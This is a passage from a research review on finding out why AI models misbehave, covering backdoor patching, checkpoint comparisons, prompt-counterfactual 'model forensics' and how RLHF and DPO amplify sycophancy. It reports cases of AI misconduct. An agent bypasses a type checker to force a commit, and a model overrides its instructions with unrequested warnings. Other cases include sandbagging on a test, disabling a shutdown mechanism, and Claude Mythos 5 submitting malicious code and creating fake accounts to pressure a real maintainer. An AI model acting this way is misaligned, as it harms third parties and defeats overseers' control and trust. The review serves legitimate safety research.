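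Yu and colleagues had more consistent success with a single direction, the sum of the 32 heads' average outputs. Adding it to the network's state at the best layer set off the backdoors in 27% to 100% of runs without the trigger. Subtracting it in triggered runs reduced five of the six backdoors to 25% or less, but Qwen's harmful compliance fell only to 56%.

Some of these reductions may be superficial. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a LessWrong post whose author reproduced the main results, points out that attack success rate counts only one exact response, so a model that refuses with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counts as cured.

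### Why a reward could leave the same picture

Patching showed that certain heads respond to the trigger and make the planted response more likely. It gave no information about the poisoned examples, which Yu and colleagues knew about because they had written them. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) did link a backdoor to particular examples. Removing the 10% of training examples that a tracing method ranked as most responsible cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

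If the data had instead been clean but a developer had rewarded the model for refusing whenever the trigger appeared, training would still have had to connect the trigger to refusal, and it could have used the same heads. A patching score depends only on the prompts and the finished weights, so two training histories that led to the same weights would give identical scores. Different histories are unlikely to produce exactly the same weights, but they could plausibly produce similar circuits because training often reuses mechanisms the network already has.

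*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* describes such reuse in models with backdoors, planted during pretraining, that make them switch languages. Some of the heads that process the trigger also normally encode the output language. These shared heads make up 18% to 43% of all heads in either group (Jaccard indices of 0.18 to 0.43). A reward for switching languages could act on the same heads.

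Some evidence suggests that different training methods leave different traces in a model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compares models on mathematics problems before and after training. Online reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's newly generated answers, made internal activity stronger and more varied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. But these results are averages over a whole network, and they don't identify the source of any particular failure.

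### Patching between checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Researchers can give the same prompt to checkpoints from before and after a training stage, then copy internal states from one to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary patching, in which the weights stay fixed and the prompts differ. Comparing checkpoints tests the effect of the training stage, so it gives some evidence about where a behavior came from.

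Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, applied activation patching to a conditional failure, in which a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They tested Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, two model families with public checkpoints from successive stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning. The cue's effect grew between the DPO and final checkpoints in 12 of 13 comparisons.

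In one model from each family, they then ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, this moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The shift was similar in both directions, so the interaction must be fairly small here.

The swap also works outside the middle layers. In the first round of controls, some random sets of layers in Tulu moved 63% to 74% of the difference, and those sets included a later layer with an important head. In a second round that avoided all the relevant layers, every random set moved less than 30%.

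Gupta and colleagues also investigated where these heads came from. Copying some of the heads' weights from the pretrained model into the finished one barely changed how often it switched answers, which suggests that later training had not built the mechanism. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it switch as often in chat format as a model with full supervised fine-tuning. It therefore seems that pretraining created the heads, chat examples brought them into use, and reinforcement learning strengthened their influence.

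Patching between models has also transferred broader misbehaviour. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. Afterwards, 7.2% of its answers to test questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's stored representations of the conversation, 4.8% of its answers were misaligned. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that exchanging just eight dimensions of the internal state removed or transferred a large part of the gain in mathematical ability from reinforcement learning.

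*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes patching between a supervised checkpoint and the final model to test whether later training had changed how the network represents a carried digit. The patching showed no sign of a change, but with only 15 pairs of problems it could easily have missed one.

### What a comparison of stages leaves open

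Even a successful swap can trace the failure only to a whole training stage. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, warns that released checkpoints differ in data, objective, update size and training history all at once. Tulu 3's reinforcement-learning stage introduced a new reward, but it also trained the model on a particular set of prompts. The size of the update may matter too. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, where the cue's effect did not grow, this stage changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

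Changing only the training examples can substantially reorganise a network's computation, so such a reorganisation may not indicate a change of objective. Zhou fine-tuned copies of the same model on identical answers, with the same objective and number of updates. Some prompts requested the answer's format in ordinary words, and others used an invented code. Zhou then measured how much the change in the late layers depended on the new state of the earlier ones. This interaction was 5.56 logits larger with the codes in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 logits larger in Llama-3.1-8B.

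The same interaction can distort a comparison between checkpoints. Across five released pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, inserting the tuned model's late layers shifted the output towards the tuned model's preferred word by 0.76 logits when the earlier layers came from the pretrained model, and by 2.44 logits when they came from the tuned model. An investigator who tested only the first combination would attribute less than a third as large an effect to the late layers as one who tested only the second.

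A training stage can also amplify a fault that an earlier stage introduced. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracks quirks that Tülu 3 learned from its supervised examples. Later training sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened them, with no clear pattern, but they generally persisted. So if a failure grows during reinforcement learning, the reward may be amplifying a data artifact from an earlier stage.

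Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, got further by combining patching with a controlled change to the training data. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Supervised fine-tuning had changed the answers of two models with public checkpoints, and patching showed that from the middle layers onward this change passed through the part of the prompt after the text. Patching could not identify which training examples had caused the change.

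Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. This made the model better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but worse than chance at judging chat messages.

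## Agents built on Kimi and DeepSeek: intention or mistake

Value-driven sabotage requires a model to know that its work departs from the request, and neither a circuit nor a comparison of checkpoints can establish that it knows this. Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda have tried to find out using little more than changes to prompts. They call this work model forensics, in which an investigator starts with a bad action a model has already taken and tries to work out why the model took it.

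*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes a bad action as misalignment if the model knew that it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. The difference matters for the remedy. If an agent deletes the code that monitors it to make a program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough, but an agent that meant to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

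Misalignment and mistakes in this sense are defined by the mechanism behind a behavior, whatever its origin. Misalignment is broader than value-driven sabotage, because an agent that knowingly skips tedious work violates the user's intent but can do so without representing the user as someone it shouldn't serve. Mistakes are broader than data artifacts, because a model can misread an unclear prompt regardless of its training text.

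The group's paper, *Model Incrimination*, describes a two-step protocol. The investigator reads the model's written reasoning to collect hypotheses, then tests them, mainly with prompt counterfactuals. The reasoning may be misleading, so the investigator does not treat it as proof. The group practised on six environments in which models did something worrying. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, the group looks for independent experiments that support the same explanation.

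### Whistleblowing with several motives

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, who also attempted the DeepSeek replication, asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email seeking money from investors. The company's files included a legal review, which revealed that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi was told to make the pitch as compelling as possible, but in 65% of runs it added warnings about the surveillance to the email. The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the worrying content with something mundane. DeepSeek V3.2 never raised the matter, even with the original review.

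Kimi's reasoning included concerns about ethics, the law, investors' interests and the company's reputation, so the researchers removed the basis for each concern in turn. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate from 65% to 35%. Edits aimed at legal concerns, investor protection and risk each lowered it by about ten points, and removing the company's interests made almost no difference. The rate approached zero, at about 3%, only when the researchers removed several factors together.

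Kimi's own explanations did not match these effects well. It endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, so ranking the causes by how often Kimi cited them would have put them in the wrong order.

Testing one factor at a time could also mislead. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but Singh and Kroiz report that it lowered the rate notably after they had removed several other motives. The size of this interaction is uncertain. In one combined version the rate fell only from 18% to 13%, and with 100 runs per version, a five-point difference would be no larger than its standard error.

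Singh and Kroiz also distinguish reasons to speak up from conditions that make the model act on those reasons, such as the absence of a human who will check the email. Such a condition should interact with the reasons, so that removing it matters a lot when they are strong and hardly at all when there are none.

Kimi's disclosure rate also varied with the recipient. It disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in only 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and Kroiz concluded that the recipient's financial stake influences disclosure, because a model driven purely by ethics would have disclosed more evenly. That is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose, and therefore which facts belong in it. A person who strongly objected to the surveillance might still not mention it in a letter to a landlord.

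Kimi's behaviour here looks like a value overriding a request, but it isn't sabotage in the usual sense, because the warnings were in plain view. Kimi may not have known it was violating the user's intent. In one run, it reasoned that a more honest email would still follow the spirit of its instructions.

### A shortcut around a blocked commit

Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, had the simpler job of adding an automatic type checker to a software library, adding a small marker file, and committing that file to the project's history. The library already contained many type errors, so the new checker blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the checker. It bypassed the checker in 13% of runs, often after remarking that the errors would take a lot of work to fix.

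Kimi took the shortcut steadily less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. A simple misunderstanding of the task is unlikely, because Kimi never said the errors should stay when asked about the same situation in the third person.

Taking the shortcut doesn't show that Kimi knew the user would object. To test that, the researchers let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the shortcut. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing the errors. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and added that they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it.

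Such a test is weaker still when there are few workarounds to study. At a rate of 13%, 200 runs would produce only 26. If, for illustration, a model chose the narrow review 10% of the time after honest work and 30% of the time after a workaround, comparing those 26 runs with the other 174 would miss the difference about three times in ten.

### A document that R1 read as an instruction

In another environment, DeepSeek R1 saw documentation about what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well on a mathematics test, and then underperformed on the test. Its reasoning suggested that it often interpreted the document as an instruction to do badly and was trying to comply, although the underperformance looks like a strategy for avoiding those consequences.

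A test that could distinguish the two explanations would keep the document and add that the user wants the highest possible score regardless. Deleting the document would not distinguish them, because it would remove both the consequences and the supposed instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a similar clarification on models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, apparently to preserve themselves. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. This supports confusion as the explanation, although a clear order might also override a weak tendency towards self-preservation.

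The researchers suggest that R1's misreading may come from reinforcement learning, where most things in a model's environment are relevant to its task, so the model may learn to treat any surprising document as guidance. If so, both the reward for completing tasks and the kind of tasks used in training would play a part. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining R1 in environments that contain irrelevant documents.

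### What a prompt counterfactual measures

Activation patching sets a mediator directly. With a prompt counterfactual, the researcher instead edits an input, X, to try to change a belief or motive, M, and then measures the action, Y. This gives the total effect of the edit, which equals the effect through M only if the edit affects Y only through M.

| Edit | What the edit should change | What else it might change |
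|---|---|---|
| Remove the ethical content from the legal review | Concern about human rights | How serious the legal and financial risks appear |
| Reduce the number of type errors | Expected effort | The chance of success, and how long the agent works before giving up |
| Make the agent note after each turn whether it is at risk of cheating | Attention to a possible error of judgement | The impression that someone is monitoring it |
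| State that the target of an attack is real | Belief that the target is part of a simulation | Attention to the rules, or suspicion of a test |

The edit in the third row comes from another test of Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to write a prompt that would improve GPT-3.5's mathematics, but it often put the answers to the validation questions in the prompt. It stopped when it had to report on the risk of doing this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats this as evidence of poor judgement. But a model that cheated knowingly might also stop if the reports made it expect to be caught.

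The researchers also warn of interactions like the one involving Sweden, and of incomplete edits. If other files still imply that the client is abusive, removing one paragraph leaves part of the ethical concern in place, and the comparison understates the concern's effect.

If researchers can measure the belief as well as the action, they can correct for an incomplete edit. Suppose that a clarification lowers the share of runs in which an agent takes its target to be simulated from 80% to 30%, and that attacks fall from 60% to 40%. If the clarification affects attacks only through this belief, then dividing one change by the other gives the belief's effect:

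effect of M on Y = (change in Y) / (change in M) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

In runs where the clarification changed the belief, holding that belief would raise the chance of an attack by an estimated 40 percentage points. This instrumental-variable estimate is invalid if the clarification affects the action other than by changing the belief, or if the belief is measured incorrectly.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

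In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately given them access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope, affecting real people or organisations, in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

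Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one proposed mediator was a belief that nothing outside the exercise was real. If that belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. They started with a summary of the agent's work up to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. They tried nine different numbers of clarifications. Mythos 5 resumed the task 25 times for each, while another model supplied realistic responses to its commands. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

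After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate was probably at least 89%. The ratio described above is close to zero because the edits considerably changed the model's stated belief but hardly changed its actions.

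This is good evidence against the proposed mediator, but the researchers measured the belief by asking a question outside the task, and something else may have guided Mythos 5 during the task. The result also depends on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

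Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate incident where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So believing that the environment is real may still have some influence on the model's actions, but only when the model is certain.

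The decision to attack could also have produced the stated belief. This would resemble the hiring example, in which the sentence announcing a rejection had almost no effect on the decision. In the runs with 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Anthropic showed outputs from its own incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A drive to finish the task could therefore be a hidden common cause of the attack and the statements that justified it.

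Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They also point to 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. This one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a model arguing for the correct conclusion would have needed bad arguments less. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did.

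The model's belief about whether it has permission may be a better candidate for the mediator. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack significantly lowered the attack rate. However, a model could simply obey an explicit prohibition without changing its belief about what the exercise allowed.

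Mythos 5's behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either category. When asked, it could say the attack was out of scope, which suggests misalignment, but while working it often reasoned as though the attack were legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues think its motive was probably to complete the assigned task, which would not be value-driven sabotage.

The origin of the biased reasoning is also unresolved. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured convenient conclusions, but they lacked access to the training process. Anthropic examined it and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. In a separate test, adding more training environments designed for alignment reduced the biased reasoning, but this does not show what originally caused it.

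### Can prompts reveal a motive?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise this kind of research because an apparently deceptive act could come from several processes, including obedience to ambiguous instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing tasks, and a genuine goal. They argue that many studies lack the controls needed to tell these apart, and that claims about causes inside a model need stronger evidence than claims about its behaviour.

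The forensics group agrees that the same behaviour can have different motives. It therefore derives different predictions from each hypothesis and combines experiments with different weaknesses. This worked fairly well for the blocked commit, where the effort and misunderstanding hypotheses predicted different results, but it works less well when nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. In one environment that Singh and Kroiz built, R1's deception turned out to come from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. None of the other models they studied showed this tendency.

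A deeper objection is that models may not have stable motives. One part of a network might produce an action while another represents it as wrong. The group replies that it uses "motive" only for a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. This definition justifies calling Kimi K2 Thinking lazy, because the number of errors predicts how often it takes the shortcut. The definition is less helpful for deciding what a model knows. Mythos 5 gave one account of the maintainer when asked and acted on another, so there may be no single answer to whether it knew.

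The group largely concedes that the absence of a cover-up is weak evidence of innocence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have detected the motive. One way to check this is to run the test on a model known to be acting deliberately.

The group tested two cases. In the first, an agent repays a friend but also has a hidden assignment to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the second, an agent makes the ordinary repayment, and the researchers then change that letter throughout its record. Both agents appear to have paid the wrong person, but only the first intended to. If a method cannot distinguish these cases, its failure to find intent elsewhere is weak evidence that there was none.

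### Systematic and random errors

Another approach is to ask whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Hägele and colleagues measured the incoherence of errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. An incoherence of 0 means that a model makes the same error every time, and 1 means that its errors are entirely random. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Random failure is therefore a serious alternative to a hidden aim as an explanation when an agent goes wrong late in a long task.

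The measure cannot identify intent by itself. Suppose an agent repeats one task and fails with probability p, and we count a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The bias is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is 1 − p. Kimi K2 Thinking took its shortcut 13% of the time, so the incoherence would be 0.87. Its errors would count as mostly random, even though the experiments suggest that it took the shortcut deliberately. Mythos 5's attack with 16 clarifications would have an incoherence of 0, but only because it attacked every time.

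The split is more informative across many tasks. When R1 wrote code for CrowdStrike's Tibetan control system, it might have failed every time on about a quarter of the tasks, or occasionally on each of them. CrowdStrike's unpublished results for repeated runs of each task could distinguish these patterns. If the Tibetan client made R1 fail consistently on tasks it otherwise completed securely, random error would be a poor explanation. But both a value and a data artifact could produce that pattern, because a model can reproduce a bad example from its training text just as consistently as it can act on an aim. Scattered failures wouldn't rule out sabotage either, since a model might write bad code only some of the time to avoid detection.

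Hägele and colleagues also point out that their method needs a well-defined correct answer. A security test provides one for code, but no comparable standard exists for judging whether Kimi should have warned the investors.

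## Sycophancy: biased preferences and the pressure of optimisation

Prompt experiments and patching provide little evidence about why training produced a failure. Sycophancy is a good case for studying this because fairly simple mathematics connects it to a common training method.

Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In one test question, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A sycophantic model agrees. This is a conditional failure, triggered by the user's stated belief, which doesn't change the right answer. Some researchers use the word more broadly to include flattery.

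### How raters' choices become a reward

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that predicts these choices. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer y to another answer y′ is

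P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

An answer that scores 1 point more than another should therefore win 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the assistant's probability distribution over answers, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and β is the weight of the penalty. A lower β lets optimisation move the assistant further towards high-scoring answers.

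### The covariance result

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Optimisation multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the pressure of optimisation, which is 1 divided by the penalty weight. The notation above is that of *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).)

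Let g be 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other. Shapira and colleagues proved that optimisation changes the rate of sycophancy by

E[g] under π* − E[g] under π₀ = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

When optimisation is weak, the change in sycophancy is roughly Cov(g, r)/β, where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when g and r tend to be high together, so sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers score higher on average than the others. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the direction of the change.

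For example, suppose a model gives a sycophantic answer to a question 30% of the time, and every sycophantic answer scores d points more than every correct one. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of a sycophantic answer by e^(d/β), where β is the penalty weight. The original odds are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. If d and β are both 1, the odds become 0.43 × 2.72 = 1.16, which is a rate of 54%.

| Reward advantage of sycophantic answers | No optimisation | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 |
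|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 41% | 54% |
| 1 | 30% | 54% | 76% |

The covariance formula gives the same result. With an advantage of 1 and a weight of 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1) = 0.361 and Z is 0.7 + 0.3e = 1.515, so the rate rises by 0.361/1.515, or 24 percentage points.

The factor 0.3 × 0.7 means the starting model matters too. If it were sycophantic only 1% of the time, the same reward and penalty would raise the rate to 2.7%.

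### Bias in the comparisons

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward advantage to comparisons between a sycophantic answer and a correction. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the average reward advantage across these pairs equals the average log odds that raters prefer the sycophantic answer.

The kind of answer that usually wins can still have a lower average score. Suppose that 90% of sycophantic answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10%, which are crudely flattering, win only 1% of the time. Sycophantic answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log odds of winning are −0.09. If all corrections score the same, very weak optimisation would slightly reduce sycophancy. Stronger optimisation, with a penalty weight of 1, would raise it from 30% to 37%, because the model would almost stop giving the crude answers and would give the popular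 ones more often.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

Some evidence suggests that raters favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

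Agreement is often appropriate, however, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in three datasets. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margins were +3.4, +23.4 and −2.3 points respectively. The bias therefore varies a lot with who rates the answers, what they rate and what instructions they receive.

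Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset in which most users are right could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward. The Bradley–Terry analysis leaves this out because it fits each prompt's scores separately.

### Experiments and a proposed correction

To measure the reward advantage, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

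They then sampled N answers from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had an advantage and fell where it had a disadvantage. The theory predicts this, but the test isn't demanding because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The scores may also partly reflect style, since the instruction to support the user could have produced a more encouraging tone. The experiment didn't test the link to raters' bias, because it didn't examine the human comparisons behind the reward models.

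Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the starting model's sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. In the example with an advantage of 1, λ is 1 at either penalty weight, which cancels the advantage and returns the rate to 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction produces the model closest to the ordinary optimised model among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one.

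They have not tested the correction in training. The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and optimisation might exploit the detector's mistakes. It also changes the objective to deal with a bias that came from the raters, so its success would not show that the problem began with the objective.

### Why the effect has no unique shares

In the example, biased comparisons have no effect on the assistant if the developer never optimises against the reward model. Optimisation has no effect on sycophancy if the comparisons are unbiased. With a penalty weight of 1, the interaction is

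54 − 30 − 30 + 30 = 24 points

This is the entire increase. Removing either the bias or the optimisation would prevent all of it, so each seems 100% responsible, as with two network components that a behaviour needs together. If we add the causes one at a time, the first gets no credit and the second gets all of it. We could assign half to each, but that split would be a convention rather than something we had measured.

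Epidemiologists often find that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes add up to more than 100%. For example, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites published estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths due to each of five risk factors, and the shares add up to 115.8%.

Mediation analysis doesn't solve the problem either. In RLHF as described above, the raters' choices affect the assistant only through the reward model, so the natural indirect effect of biased comparisons equals their total effect. This identifies the path, but not how much of the sycophancy comes from the bias and how much from the optimisation.

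We therefore can't assign a unique share of the sycophancy to the objective here, but we can say whether a specified change would have prevented it. Either using unbiased comparisons or skipping the optimisation would have kept the rate at 30%. Halving the reward advantage or doubling the penalty weight would each have limited it to 41%, because the rate depends only on the ratio d/β. Doubling the penalty weight would also weaken everything useful that the assistant learns from the reward, whereas better comparisons would not necessarily do so.

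A real case seems to have involved a similar combination. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiments that removed the changes one at a time.

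### Varying the data and the objective

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, varied the data and the objective separately. They measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer to a multiple-choice question after the user objected. Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) raised the rate from 12% to 32%. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one.

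When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and preferred answers but used ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO, sycophancy rose by less than half as much. Six other objectives that contrast preferred with rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. Blank and colleagues also kept DPO and changed the models that wrote the answers. The trained model was generally more sycophantic when the model that wrote the preferred answers was much more sycophantic than the one that wrote the rejected answers. The data and the objective therefore interact, but the effect isn't pure interaction as in the worked example, because ordinary fine-tuning also had some effect.

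The pairs did not favour sycophancy. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. If raters' bias towards agreement were the whole explanation, training on these pairs should have reduced sycophancy. Blank and colleagues concluded that the model had picked up a faint difference between the two sources, spread across the whole dataset. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs had little effect.

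The experiment is consistent with the covariance result. DPO has no separate reward model, but one can calculate an implicit reward from how training changed each answer's probability, and the covariance formula then holds automatically. The experiment instead casts doubt on inferring a visible bias in the comparisons from a reward that favours sycophancy.

Preference training does not always increase sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on three benchmarks. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and most of the sycophancy was already there before it. On a test in which users argued against correct answers, OLMo 3's sycophancy rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. If DPO had multiplied the odds by the same factor as in Blank and colleagues'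 test, the rate would have reached 84%. DPO's effect must therefore depend heavily on the questions or the kind of objection.

Both teams found that Tülu 3 became less likely to give up correct answers during its original DPO stage. But when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its preference data with answers from the two Qwen3 models, DPO more than doubled its sycophancy. A claim that "DPO causes sycophancy" is therefore incomplete without a description of the data.

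Yang and colleagues' results don't rule out human preferences as a cause either. Other models generated much of the supervised fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training, so biased preferences could have been an indirect cause.

### Are preference labels data or part of the objective?

A preference label records which of two answers a rater chose. Labels look like data, because developers collect them, store them and can replace them without changing any training code. They also contain the accidental flaws expected in data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements that raters make under instructions and time pressure, and on which reasonable people may disagree.

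But the labels also determine what training rewards. In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model with the fixed objective of predicting the labels, so at this stage the labels are data. The developer then trains the assistant using the reward model's scores, so the labels now determine the objective. Biased labels are therefore a training-data cause of the reward model's bias and a training-objective cause of the assistant's sycophancy.

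DPO combines the two stages by training the assistant directly on the labels, with a simple loss and no separate reward model (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). Under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF lead to the same assistant, so it would be odd to call the same biased labels a data problem in one case and an objective problem in the other. DPO's formula stays the same whatever the labels are, which suggests calling them data, but reversing every label has the same effect as reversing the sign of the reward. In OLMo 3, this reversal reduced sycophancy to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues trained on the Qwen3 pairs alone.

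Automated judges make it even harder to separate the effects of the objective from those of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rewards from an AI judge that followed written grading instructions. Instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness led to 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. These instructions were part of the objective, but if a developer used the same judge to label pairs of answers and then trained on those pairs with DPO, the instructions would influence the model through a dataset.

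It is more useful to specify what a developer could change: the prompts, the answers, the labels, the loss function or the penalty weight. For example, a developer could have independent raters relabel the same pairs, retrain with everything else fixed, and measure how much sycophancy falls. The result would mean the same thing whether one called the labels data or part of the objective.

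## OpenAI's goblins: a reward that acted through later training data

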